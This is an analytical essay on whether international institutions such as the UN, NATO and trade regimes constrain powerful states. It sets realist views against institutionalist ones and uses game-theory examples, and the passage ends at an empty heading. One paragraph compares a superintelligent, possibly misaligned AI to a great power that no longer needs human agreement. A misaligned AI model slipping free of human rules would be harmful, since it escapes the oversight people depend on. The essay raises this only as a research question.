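# Whether International Institutions Constrain Powerful States

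## What does it mean for an institution to constrain a powerful state?

Governments have built institutions such as the United Nations, the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund to regulate how they trade, lend, fight and disarm. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether these institutions hold back the strongest states or only the weaker ones. In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum on 20 January, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney (2026) said that countries like his had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false. They knew that "the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient", that trade rules weighed more heavily on some states than others, and that international law was applied more or less strictly depending on who was accused and who was the victim.

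Carney said Canada went along with the fiction because it was useful, since American dominance helped to supply open sea lanes and a stable financial system. He compared such countries to a greengrocer in an essay by the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who puts a communist slogan in his shop window every morning without believing it. Carney said great powers had begun to use tariffs and supply chains as weapons, and that it was time to take the sign down. He gave the speech amid American threats to Greenland. It won a standing ovation but did not impress President Donald Trump, Berry and Shelton reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* (2026). A reply from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the greengrocer comparison false, arguing that supporters of the order had sincerely believed in it. The reply granted that great powers used the rules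 to deploy their power, but questioned whether smaller states would have preferred that they use some other method.

Carney was arguing for closer cooperation among middle-sized countries, and his speech is testimony more than evidence. He called the story only *partly* false, and he said that Canada had benefited from the order's predictability. That is hard to reconcile with rules that never constrained strong states at all, though a steady American interest could have produced the same predictability without rules. Distinguishing between these two explanations is most of the difficulty of the subject, and it requires a few definitions.

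### Anarchy, institutions and power

International relations scholars use the word *anarchy* to mean that no higher authority can enforce rules on states. John Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, warns against taking it to mean chaos. No court backed by police can hold a state to a treaty the way one can hold a firm to a contract, so enforcement depends on whether other states care to act.

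An *international institution* is a set of negotiated rules for how states may cooperate and compete, often run by an organisation with staff and a budget. This is close to Mearsheimer's definition. He rejects a looser one, under which any recognised pattern of behaviour counts, because it would include war as well as tariff agreements. Scholars also disagree about whether the organisation is part of the institution. The survey chapter *International Security Institutions* reports that Robert Keohane includes it, while Oran Young treats the two as separate. The disagreement matters little here because, as Mearsheimer points out, the organisation does not compel states to obey; they must choose to follow the rules they wrote.

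In this setting, a state is powerful if it has a good *outside option*, which is what it would get if an agreement ended or had never existed. Carney points to great powers' market size, military capacity and leverage to dictate terms, which for now let them act alone. In an invented example, a trade agreement is worth 10 to a large economy and 10 to a small one. Without it, the large economy would still get 8, mostly from its home market, and the small one would get 2. The large economy would lose 2 by leaving and the small one would lose 8, so the same treaty constrains the large economy much less. States in the small economy's position have the most to gain from rules that everyone keeps, and Ambos and Scheybani (2026) argue in *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order* that self-interest makes commitment to international law essential for them.

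### An exemption in writing

Some exemptions for powerful states are written into the rules. The Charter of the United Nations declares all members equal in sovereignty, forbids them to threaten or use force against another state, and obliges them to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Ten of the Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms, and five are permanent: China, France, Russia (in the seat of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27, any non-procedural decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members are in favour.

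A permanent member that invades a neighbour breaks the Charter's ban on force, just as any other state would, but it can use its veto to stop the Security Council from responding. On 23 December 1989, for example, the United States, Britain and France vetoed a draft resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama.

The great powers insisted on this arrangement from the start. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, traces the formula to a deal between the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States at Yalta in February 1945. Smaller states fought it at the San Francisco conference later that year. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy of the draft. The exemption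 was needed to get the strongest states to join, and the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had faltered without the United States. Governments also accepted that a great power should be able to block enforcement measures that might involve its own forces.

The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes on the record by the permanent members as of 7 April 2026: 156 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 22 by China and 18 by France.

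The drafters put one limit on the veto. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Members often observed this rule in the early years, and the Council's official record of practice lists eight cases between 1946 and 1951. One scholar counted sixteen failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990, and Security Council Report finds that abstention on this ground has been extremely rare since 1960. The other members cannot vote to remove the veto, because Article 108, in *Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter, requires all five permanent members to ratify any amendment.

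Each permanent member can also use its veto against the other four. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of a panel of experts that helped to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft, as Anadolu reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The rule that protects the United States thus also denied it a UN panel it wanted, although the vote did not prevent it from monitoring Iran with its own agencies.

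### Compliance and constraint

A state *complies* with a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, for whatever reason. An institution *constrains* a state when it changes what the state would otherwise have done. People often confuse the two, which can be badly misleading. For example, a landlocked country that never wanted submarines could sign a treaty banning them and comply fully for a century without the treaty having any effect on its behaviour.

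The Security Council veto provides a real case close to this. In 2015 a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against credible Council drafts to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. By early 2026, 130 member states had signed, according to Security Council Report. The only permanent members among them were France and the United Kingdom, and neither had cast a veto since the Panama vote of 1989. Their conduct has fit the promise since 2015, but it also did for the quarter-century before. The promise might still bind a future British or French government that is tempted to break it, but so far they have complied without any visible constraint. Russia, the United States and China, which have cast every veto since 1990, have not signed. Researchers call this pattern *selection*, meaning that states tend to join agreements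 they already meant to keep.

The opposite error, assuming that a treaty did not constrain a state because the state broke it, is just as easy to make. Suppose a state would have built 1,000 missiles, a treaty allows it 200, and it builds 300. This would count as a failure in a simple tally of violations, even though the treaty prevented 700 missiles from being built. The essay *How compliance understates effectiveness* (2014) distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, using the second word only for whether the law changed a state's behaviour, which is nearly what "constraint" means here.

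Some scholars have urged political scientists to leave the study of compliance entirely to lawyers. Tonya Putnam (2019) considers this an over-correction that makes it harder to see how law affects behaviour. She seems right, because observers can often check whether a state kept a rule, even though they can never see what it would have done without the rule. Compliance is therefore a reasonable place to start, though it is not enough on its own.

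### How strong a constraint?

Constraint comes in degrees, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let $b$ be what an act is worth to a state, $c$ what the act would cost if the institution did not exist (in money, soldiers, the anger of neighbours), and $p$ the extra cost that the institution adds. The state goes ahead when

$$b > c + p.$$

If $b$ is smaller than $c$, the state would not have acted even without the institution, so $p$ is irrelevant, as with the landlocked country and its submarines. If $b$ lies between $c$ and $c + p$, the institution *stops the act*. If $b$ is larger than $c + p$, the state still acts, and the institution has only *reduced the state's net gain*. Most acts come in several versions, and an institution that makes one version less attractive can push a state towards another. This weaker effect *changes how the state acts*, but the state still gets most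 of what it wanted.

Rules on oil tankers are a clear case of a constraint on how an activity is carried out, since the oil trade continued in different ships. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) cites research by Ronald Mitchell, which found that new rules about the kinds of tanks ships could use sharply affected how much oil crews deliberately discharged into the ocean. The research controlled for other plausible causes, so it is good evidence that rules can alter conduct, but it concerns shipping states in general and a matter on which no great power's safety depended.

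An institution can constrain a state by attaching an unwelcome consequence to an act it still allows, as the UN now does with the veto. Since April 2022 the General Assembly, in which every member has a seat, must meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The country that cast the veto has no duty to speak, but Security Council Report notes that every such country has chosen to, which suggests that they would rather explain themselves than leave the criticism unanswered. The debates can't be a very strong deterrent, however, since vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most in any year since 1986. That count does not prove that the debates had no effect, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave permanent members more reasons to use the veto in those years, and the statistics don't include vetoes that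 a government considered and dropped. Consequences of this kind may make no difference to any one decision that a state cares about and still, over many decisions, deter acts that were barely worth doing.

The failed American draft on Iran is an example of an act stopped outright. Institutions can do this most easily when the act requires their participation, such as creating a UN panel, which no state can do alone. Acts that a state can carry out with its own army or customs officers are a much harder test.

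The extra cost $p$ can be negative, since an institution may make it easier for a strong state to get its way, for instance by making its policy look legitimate. An institution may also change $b$, if years of working within the rules alter what a government wants. A weaker constraint can matter more than a stronger one. A rule that changes how a great power fights a war could save more lives than one that stops it from raising a tariff.

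Carney's phrase "when convenient" describes a state for which $b$ exceeds $c + p$. This can happen even when $p$ is well above zero, and the phrase leaves open how often $c + p$ is larger.

### Two answers

Mearsheimer states the realist view that institutions reflect the distribution of power in the world and rest on the great powers' self-interested calculations. On this view, institutions therefore have no independent effect on what states do and matter only on the margins.

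Liberal institutionalists such as Keohane and Martin answer that self-interested states build institutions to get information, reach agreements more easily and make promises more credible. This lets states cooperate where they would otherwise fail. They argue that institutions work alongside power without replacing it, but still make a difference after accounting for power and interests.

Both camps assume that the international system is anarchic and that states look after their own interests. Keohane and Martin expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. The camps disagree about how large $p$ is for a strong state when $b$ is large.

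People who study artificial intelligence have taken up the question because a *superintelligent AI*, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, might stand to humanity roughly as a great power stands to a small country. It might do so well on its own that it would not need human agreement. Such a system might also be *misaligned*, with goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. One hope is that law, treaties and trade would restrain it even then. The record of powerful states is one of the few sources of evidence on whether rules can constrain a party that much stronger than the rest.

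## Why do realists say institutions only mirror power?

Realists doubt institutions because of what they believe about states. Mearsheimer published his critique in the winter of 1994–95, three years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Western governments hoped to keep the peace by extending their institutions into Eastern Europe. He thought power politics still applied, though Bill Clinton had said as a candidate that "the cynical calculus of pure power politics simply does not compute" in the new era.

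### Why states that want only to survive compete for power

His argument starts from five assumptions:

1. The international system is anarchic, so no authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some military capacity to hurt others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change.
4. States want, above all, to survive.
5. States plan strategically for their survival, though they sometimes miscalculate, partly because rivals have reason to mislead them.

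None of these describes an aggressive state, and Mearsheimer stresses that they make states compete only in combination. A country whose neighbour has a large army and a friendly government can't be sure that the friendliness is sincere, or that the next government will share it. The army could overrun it, and no higher authority would come to its rescue. A government that wants its country to survive will therefore arm as a precaution. The neighbour will reason the same way when it sees the new weapons, and buy more of its own. Scholars call this the *security dilemma*.

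The argument weakens if any of its assumptions fails. For instance, if governments could reliably read each other's intentions, two peaceful neighbours could both keep small armies. Liberal institutionalists build on this point, because institutions can supply information. But that information has limits, since inspectors who count missiles still can't tell what a future government will want.

Mearsheimer derives three patterns of behaviour. States fear one another, even as allies. Britain and France had been close to West Germany for almost forty-five years, yet they began to worry about a united Germany as soon as the Cold War ended. States also rely on themselves for security and treat alliances as temporary. Finally, they try to become more powerful than their rivals, because the strongest state is the safest. Realists disagree about this last pattern. Mearsheimer calls his own view *offensive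 realism*. *Defensive realists*, who he says include Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco, think states mainly try to preserve the existing balance of power. Such states should find it easier to accept a treaty that freezes that balance.

### Relative gains and cheating

States still cooperate in the world realists describe. Germany and the Soviet Union worked together against Poland in 1939, and the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. But Mearsheimer thinks two worries limit cooperation.

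One worry concerns *relative gains*, meaning what a state gains from an agreement compared with what the other side gains. A simple formula, of the kind Grieco used, shows how this can sink a profitable deal. Let $V$ be a country's own gain, $W$ its partner's gain, and $k$ how much the country minds falling behind. The deal is then worth

$$U = V - k(W - V).$$

Suppose a trade deal would bring one country 5 and its partner 8. If the first country cares only about its own gain, $k$ is 0, the deal is worth 5 to that country, and it signs. If $k$ is 1, the deal is worth 2, and the country still signs. If $k$ is 2, the deal is worth −1, and the country turns it down even though it would have made the country richer.

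Governments might reason this way because wealth pays for weapons, so a trading partner that gains more today could be a better-armed enemy tomorrow. Mearsheimer therefore refuses to treat trade as a separate area where institutions work even if they fail in military affairs. He faults institutionalists for concentrating on the other worry, cheating. Good monitoring could assure each country that its partner would keep the trade deal, but it wouldn't change the 5 to 8 split.

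Cheating is most dangerous in military matters. A country that catches its partner breaking a tariff agreement can retaliate the next year, but it may never get the chance if an enemy secretly rearms and overruns it.

Mearsheimer cites three studies as evidence that relative gains matter even in economic affairs. Stephen Krasner found that states negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating but a great deal about who gained more. Grieco found something similar in American and European efforts to carry out agreements on non-tariff trade barriers, as did Michael Mastanduno in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

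This is respectable evidence that governments care about relative gains, but it doesn't fit Mearsheimer's main explanation of why they care. These countries were allies of the United States and posed little military threat to it. In a footnote, Mearsheimer agrees with another scholar, Robert Powell, that such concerns are hard to attribute to fears for survival. He offers commercial rivalry and the human habit of comparing oneself with others as alternative motives. Neither follows from anarchy, so an institution might be able to weaken them without first removing the fear of war.

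Keohane and Martin reply that the importance of relative gains varies. They cite Duncan Snidal, who found that concerns about relative gains are unlikely to impede cooperation much when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. For example, if a country refuses the 5-to-8 deal, its partner may strike a similar deal with a third country, and the first country then falls behind both. Keohane and Martin add that institutions can help states divide the gains by revealing who is gaining what and by evening out the gains over time.

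Mearsheimer objects that Snidal's conditions are rare. Past systems with several great powers usually had only five or six, often of very unequal strength. Snidal also conceded that relative gains have important consequences between only two states. Keohane and Martin have the stronger general argument, since Mearsheimer had written that states in a realist world *must* be motivated primarily by relative gains. But Snidal's concession matters most for the strongest states, because they have few equals.

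### What "no independent effect" means

If states compete for power, the most powerful will write rules that preserve or increase their share of it. Mearsheimer therefore treats the balance of power as the real cause of war and peace, and institutions as merely an *intervening variable*, a link between power and behaviour. He concludes that institutions have no independent effect.

This conclusion is less clear than it sounds. A general's orders may reach the front by radio. The radio doesn't determine what the orders are, but the battle would go differently without it. In the same way, an institution that carried out the great powers' wishes perfectly could still change what states do, compared with a world in which it didn't exist. On the page where he denies any independent effect, Mearsheimer also writes that institutions have "minimal influence", which is not the same as none. Realists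 make two different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the other:

- *The strong claim* is that a powerful state would behave in the same way if the institution did not exist. The extra cost $p$ that the institution adds to an act is zero.
- *The weaker claim* is that an institution can affect a powerful state, but only while the state finds the arrangement convenient. When the rules block something it badly wants, it ignores them, rewrites them or leaves.

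Under the weaker claim, $p$ can be above zero but has an upper limit. A state that is free to leave an agreement never has to accept a penalty larger than what it would lose by leaving, and a state with a good outside option would lose little.

Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) gives an example that fits the weaker claim. After the Second World War, the Bretton Woods system tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold. Waltz grants that the system strongly affected individual states. But when the United States found in 1971 that it no longer served American interests, President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold. If the system had shaped American policy at all before then, the strong claim is false for those years, but the weaker claim still holds because the effect ended when the strongest member wanted it to.

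### NATO after the Soviet Union

Mearsheimer's main example is NATO, the military alliance led by the United States. He grants that it helped prevent a third world war and win the Cold War. But he credits the stability of Cold War Europe to *bipolarity*, the division of power between two superpowers, and describes NATO as essentially an American tool for managing the Soviet threat.

In 1990, John Mearsheimer used realist reasoning to forecast that the United States would leave Europe once the Soviet threat was gone, and that NATO might then disintegrate. He also expected the European Community to weaken. Keohane and Martin quote these forecasts against him, since both organisations instead took in new members. NATO grew from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32 when Sweden joined in 2024, and the Community became the European Union and introduced a common currency.

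According to *Realism vs. Reality* in The National Interest, Mearsheimer told a gathering of European scholars that his prediction could not be tested until American troops had left Europe and NATO had disbanded. This defence doesn't work for his forecast about NATO, because the American departure was part of what he had predicted. It might work for a forecast about how Europeans would treat each other once the Americans had gone.

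Waltz admitted he too had expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear. He argues that in a basic sense it did, because its members stopped behaving like an alliance. In early July 1990 NATO announced that it would draw up new plans for its forces, and by the end of the month its main European members had announced large cuts without waiting for the plans. Waltz contrasts NATO with the March of Dimes, an American charity that turned from polio to birth defects once polio was defeated. The charity's new work was close to its old purpose, whereas NATO had lost the enemy it guaranteed its members' security against.

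Waltz argues that NATO survived mainly because the United States wanted to keep its grip on European foreign and military policy. In 1991, an American official warned European members against forming independent positions on defence. France and Germany had hoped to develop a separate European defence identity, and Waltz says the administration of George H. W. Bush quickly squelched the idea. Institutionalists point out that large organisations can become independent of the states that created them. Waltz accepts that most of the 2,640 officials at NATO's headquarters in 1993 presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but he argues that states decide what happens to such an organisation.

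This is a plausible account of why NATO survived, but Waltz produced it after the fact. He blames the mistaken forecast on an "underestimation of America's folly", and argues that a state without rivals can follow its internal impulses. As examples, he mentions lobbying by arms manufacturers who expected new customers and President Clinton's interest in voters of East European descent. Waltz explained NATO's growth by American power, but if the alliance had dissolved, realists would have pointed to the loss of the Soviet threat. His explanation does imply one forecast that could fail, which is that NATO would wither if the United States stopped wanting it, however many officials the alliance employed.

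Waltz's evidence also counts against the strong claim that institutions only mirror power, at least for weaker members. If NATO helped Washington hold back European defence plans, it changed what France and Germany did. This does not show whether NATO ever held back the United States.

### Why pay for institutions that do nothing?

Governments spend money and stake their reputations on NATO, the European Union and trade organisations. Keohane and Martin ask why rational states would do this if the organisations made no difference. Mearsheimer had suggested that American policymakers' hostility to realism kept them from seeing that it was true. Keohane and Martin rightly reply that this is hard to reconcile with the dominant role of realist ideas in policy debates, or with realists' own view of how states behave. The fifth assumption allows for occasional miscalculation, but the world's most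 capable governments would have had to repeat this error for half a century.

Waltz better explains why powerful states maintain institutions. He argues that institutions serve what those states *believe* to be their interests. But this means giving up the strong claim that institutions have no effect of their own, because an institution is worth maintaining only if it does something. The United States might still have used NATO to influence others without accepting any limits on itself. Some scholars think a dominant state can also use institutions to bind itself, but the realist Randall Schweller disputes this.

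Ruggie (1995) writes that American policymakers had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification after the Second World War, and that realist opponents of institutions resisted them at every turn. Both groups faced the same distribution of power and disagreed about what to build, so power alone can't have determined the choice. But their disagreement doesn't show that the institutions later restrained the United States.

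### Rules that last while the strong break them

Krasner gave realists another way to explain why states keep rules that they often break. His *Sovereignty* (1999) calls long-lasting norms that states frequently violate "organized hypocrisy." A central example is the norm that states should not interfere in each other's domestic affairs. Rulers have professed it for centuries and repeatedly broken it, sometimes by force and sometimes through bargains that other states were too weak to refuse. No authority decides between conflicting principles, so a strong state can usually find one that permits what it wants to do.

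For example, Waltz quotes a senior Reagan administration official who recalled a debate about whether the United States had the right to dictate another country's form of government. The participants decided that it could do so if the government was undemocratic, but that it had no right to subvert a democracy. They kept the rule against intervention but gave themselves an exception.

Krasner's work makes it harder to treat a rule's long survival as evidence that it constrains states. Waltz cites Krasner's finding, from examples over 350 years, that strong states dictated rules that applied only to the weak. These examples show that great powers can break rules and often do, but not how often the rules held them back. The hypocrisy is also a little awkward for the strong claim that institutions only mirror power. If a strong state could break a rule without consequences, its officials would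 have little reason to look for an excuse.

### Can either side's claims fail a test?

Keohane and Martin's most general complaint is that Mearsheimer makes sweeping claims and then qualifies them when they become hard to defend. He writes that every state would like to be the most formidable military power, but nobody thinks this of Switzerland or Argentina. The United States did not seek that position between the world wars either, although it could reasonably have expected to gain it. Mearsheimer also says that institutions have no independent effect, that NATO is an institution, and that NATO helped to prevent a world war. He can reconcile these statements only by crediting NATO's achievements to the balance of power behind it.

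The complaint is fair, but Keohane and Martin's own position is also hard to refute. They conclude that institutions "sometimes matter", which a single success is enough to make true. The International Energy Agency, which coordinates oil-importing countries, failed so badly in the 1979 oil crisis that Keohane himself called its actions a fiasco. He and Martin reply that a weak institution doesn't refute their position, because they never claimed that institutions always have large effects. But Keohane had chosen the case, as Mearsheimer points out, because the prospects for cooperation among rich democracies were excellent, so the failure should count as some evidence against their position.

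Mearsheimer asks for evidence that an institution made possible cooperation that fear of cheating would otherwise have prevented. He disagrees with Keohane and Martin about whether the Falklands War of 1982 provides any. Martin had studied how Britain persuaded its European Community partners to keep up sanctions on Argentina after the fighting started, by making concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer says the bargain was easy, that cheating was not the obstacle, and that the governments could have struck it without the Community. Keohane and Martin answer that the negotiations were bitter and that few countries outside the Community helped much. Japan at first refused to impose sanctions, and the United States delayed its support until after the war began.

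The comparison with non-members supports Keohane and Martin, although Britain's neighbours might have been more willing to help anyway. Most of the governments involved were not great powers, so the case is weak evidence about the strongest states.

Mearsheimer responded to Keohane and Martin and to his other critics in *A Realist Reply* (1995). He said that liberal institutionalism "is no longer a clear alternative to realism" because realism had absorbed it, and Waltz quotes this line with approval. Mearsheimer had a point about where institutions come from, since Keohane and Martin agree that the distribution of power shapes how institutions are designed.

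But realists who also accept the rest of the institutionalist case concede that institutions have some independent effect. Keohane and Martin claim instead that their theory subsumes realism, because it identifies the conditions under which realist propositions hold. Both sides can accept that institutions matter somewhat, so their disagreement is about how much and when.

### How the argument has changed since 1995

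By *Bound to Fail* (2019), Mearsheimer was openly making the weaker claim. He describes institutions as rules that great powers write and follow because they think doing so is in their interest. When the rules conflict with their vital interests, he says, great powers ignore or rewrite them. He also considers institutions indispensable for managing a closely connected world and useful to great powers for managing weaker states.

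Mearsheimer argues that the liberal order built after the Cold War provoked a backlash partly because it required states to hand substantial authority to international institutions. Institutions that had no effect on governments could hardly have provoked voters this way. He predicts that a thin set of worldwide institutions will survive alongside two "bounded" orders, one led by the United States and the other by China.

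In *War and International Politics*, Mearsheimer (2025) considers the hardest case for any institution, a great power's decision to start a war. He argues that legal and moral barriers can do little to prevent this, because great powers care most about survival and no "night watchman" will help them if they are in danger. Leaders who think their security requires a war will tend to fight it even if it breaks international law. In the notation used earlier, $b$ is so large that $p$ hardly matters.

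This narrower claim is easier to defend than the strong one. Mearsheimer describes the wars the United States fought when it had no rival as unfair fights against minor powers. Those wars rarely put American survival at risk, so his reasoning leaves more room for law to have made a difference. He also says in the article that people inside a state compete to control its institutions because rules favour whoever writes and enforces them, and he adds in a footnote that states do the same with international institutions. States would have little reason to compete for control of bodies that had no effect.

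Stacie Goddard, Paul MacDonald and Daniel Nexon criticise Mearsheimer for concentrating on military force (Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues 2026, *Correspondence*). They argue that the overwhelming majority of competition for power involves no direct use of force, and that states also compete with money, propaganda, diplomatic ties and privileges within institutions. Mearsheimer concedes in his article that a great-power war is unlikely, so they doubt that the possibility of one can explain so much. He replies that such a war would be so terrible that even a small chance of it gets governments' attention. That is a good reason to expect governments to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish how much the risk will shape a negotiation over fishing rights or tariffs, where the danger may be remote and the gains immediate.

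Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) extends the argument to 226 years of great-power competition and to the next fifty years. He writes, "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World's summary of the same title). He counts the United States, China and Russia as today's three great powers.

Rajesh Rajagopalan, another contributor to the published exchange, disputes the count of great powers. He notes that Russia's economy was only about 7 percent the size of America's in 2024, a smaller share than in 1991, and expects a contest between the United States and China alone. Mearsheimer answers that military strength makes a state a great power, and that Russia could put up a serious fight against the strongest state. The count matters for institutions because of Snidal's concession about relative gains, that states have the most reason to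 reject an agreement favoring the other side when there are only two of them. If Rajagopalan is right, the United States and China are close to that case.

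## How could rules with no enforcer bind a strong state?

Liberal institutionalists accept that no authority can make states keep their promises, so they have to explain why a self-interested state would keep them anyway. Robert Keohane came to the problem by asking why two governments that want a deal would first set up rules, committees and a headquarters when they could simply negotiate it. He gave an answer in "The Demand for International Regimes" (1982), an article included in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006), and developed it in his book *After Hegemony* (1984).

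Keohane's answer drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who had shown that people whose activities harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient result if the law settles who is liable for what, everyone has perfect information, and bargaining uses up no resources. Governments never bargain under these conditions. No world government settles liability, information is hard or impossible to get, and negotiations use up time and favours, so some deals that would benefit every party never happen. Keohane thought an institution could be worth having if it improved at least one of these conditions. He conceded that institutions supply only "bits and pieces of law", and expected them to help mainly by spreading information and making negotiations easier.

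An institution like this need not be fair. Keohane assumed that each member does at least as well by belonging as by staying out, but he noted that powerful states may have narrowed the others' alternatives beforehand, and that non-members may end up worse off. A realist could accept all of this. It is harder to explain why a powerful state would keep following the rules once they were in place, and institutionalists use the theory of repeated games to do so.

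### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose two countries agree to keep their tariffs low, and each decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of $C = 3$ a year. A country that cheats while its partner complies gets $T = 5$ for that year. The partner then finds out and stops complying too, and each country gets $D = 1$ a year from then on. Scholars call this habit of answering compliance with compliance and cheating with cheating *reciprocity*.

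In a single year, cheating is the better choice because it yields 5 rather than 3. Over a longer period, the choice depends on how much a country cares about later years. Let $\delta$ be the value it places on a payoff next year, as a fraction of the value of the same payoff now. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A government has a low $\delta$ if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon.

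A country that always complies gets

$$C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots = \frac{C}{1-\delta}.$$

A country that cheats gets $T$ once and $D$ in every later year:

$$T + \delta D + \delta^2 D + \dots = T + \frac{\delta D}{1-\delta}.$$

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $C \geq (1-\delta)T + \delta D$, which rearranges to

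$$\delta \geq \frac{T-C}{T-D}.$$

The top of the fraction is the extra payoff from a year of cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheater's payoff drops when the agreement collapses. With the numbers above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Two countries that value next year at least half as much as this year can keep the agreement going without an enforcer.

A large economy with a rich home market loses less if the agreement collapses, so its $D$ is higher. With a $D$ of 2, it needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.67 to keep the agreement, and with a $D$ of 2.5, it needs at least 0.8. At a $D$ of 3, the threshold reaches 1, which no government that prefers a payoff now to the same payoff later can meet. The large economy then does as well without the agreement as with it, so it loses nothing from retaliation. Its small partner, whose $D$ is still 1, needs a $\delta$ of only 0.5.

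So reciprocity gets weaker as the strong side's outside option improves. This result is uncomfortable for institutionalists because it follows from their own model and is close to the weaker realist claim that rules bind a great power only while the arrangement suits it. But the model also limits that claim. A state with a $D$ of 2.5 would gain by cheating this year, yet it still complies if its $\delta$ is above 0.8. It gives up a gain now to avoid losses later, which is a constraint in the sense used here.

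The two sides can also change the terms so that the small country concedes more and the large one gets 4 a year from the agreement instead of 3. The threshold for a $D$ of 3 then falls from 1 back to (5 − 4)/(5 − 3), or 0.5, and the agreement binds the large economy again, but on terms that favour it. In this model the rules have to reflect the stronger side's power in order to bind it, whereas realists often cite such lopsided rules as evidence that institutions only reflect power.

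The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other to cheat every year, cheating is the best reply for both, however patient they are. The calculation also assumes that $D$ stays fixed, but a growing state's outside option may improve from year to year.

### Making cheating less attractive

The threshold of 0.5 assumed that the partner notices the cheating within a year. If it takes two years, the cheat collects 5 twice before the agreement collapses, and the condition becomes

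$$\delta^2 \geq \frac{T-C}{T-D}.$$

When cheating takes two years to detect instead of one, an ordinary country needs a $\delta$ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Inspectors, published statistics and regular reviews can therefore keep an agreement going by shortening the delay, without punishing anyone. For a strong state with a $D$ of 2.5, detection after one year instead of two lowers the threshold from 0.89 to 0.8. Faster detection makes no difference for a state with a $D$ of 3, because its partners gain little from catching it cheating when they cannot hurt it.

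Institutionalists think information matters in military affairs too. Keohane and the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in an essay in the 1986 volume *Cooperation Under Anarchy* that a single framework could explain cooperation in both security and economics. Keohane and Martin start from the realist belief that states must plan for the worst because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Planning for the worst means giving up policies that would probably turn out better. A government that knows more about a neighbour's forces can risk more of those policies. However, the repeated-game argument depends on there being a next round, which supports Mearsheimer's view that cheating is most dangerous in military matters.

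*Reputation* matters because a state that breaks one agreement may find other governments, including those it did not harm, less willing to sign the next. Keohane, following a suggestion by the political scientist Helen Milner, compared international institutions to early credit markets. Merchants at medieval European exchanges had newsletters and credit ratings, which Keohane describes as a crude substitute for effective legal liability. A trader who did not pay would find it harder to borrow from strangers. If the strong state with a $D$ of 2.5 would also lose 1 a year through damage to its reputation, its payoff after cheating falls to 1.5 and its threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.57.

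Reputation probably restrains a state least when its partners have no alternative to dealing with it. A lender can easily turn away a bad borrower because there are others, but few governments can realistically turn away the world's largest economy, even if they no longer trust it. They may still ask it for more guarantees or keep their own commitments smaller, which does it some harm.

*Linkage* means making one agreement depend on another. In Keohane's example, a navy's passage through foreign straits may depend on wider decisions about territorial waters. Similarly, a country may be able to cut its industrial tariffs without damage only if others cut their agricultural ones. Swapping favours across subjects is difficult when governments have no common measure of what each favour is worth, and an institution makes it easier by bringing negotiators together over many issues at once.

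Linkage can bind a strong state on an issue where it needs nobody. Suppose a large economy has a $D$ of 3 in trade, so that no trade agreement can bind it, but it also wants to use its partner's harbours. The harbour payoffs are the original 5, 3 and 1. If the partner treats cheating on either agreement as cheating on both, the totals are 10 for cheating on both, 6 for keeping both and 4 after both collapse. The threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 4), or 0.67, so the trade agreement can survive. But linkage also raises the harbour agreement's threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, and a quarrel about tariffs can now end both agreements. The partner must also have something the strong state wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. Otherwise, linkage mostly helps the strong state, which can threaten to withhold its market or its protection to win an unrelated dispute.

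### Choosing which deal to make

Cheating is only one obstacle to cooperation; another is agreeing on which rule to adopt. Two countries may both want a common standard for radio equipment, for instance, but each may prefer the one its own factories already use. Once they settle on a standard, neither wants to depart from it, because its equipment would stop working abroad.

Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can help by supplying "constructed focal points". A *focal point* is an option that stands out, so each side expects the others to choose it and therefore chooses it too. Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast found that the European Court of Justice gave members of the European Community a focal point by singling out one of several acceptable ways to cooperate. John Duffield found a related pattern in NATO, where stable norms and rules kept conventional force levels steadier than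 theories based on the structure of power could explain.

A focal point can bind a strong state without any retaliation if departing from the common practice would itself leave the state worse off. But Stephen Krasner pointed out that the strongest state can also solve a coordination problem alone, by choosing the option it likes best and leaving the others to follow. An institution would then not affect which rule that state chose. It might matter later, if the state comes to prefer a different rule after everyone else has adapted to the old one.

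### Two rules for the same ships

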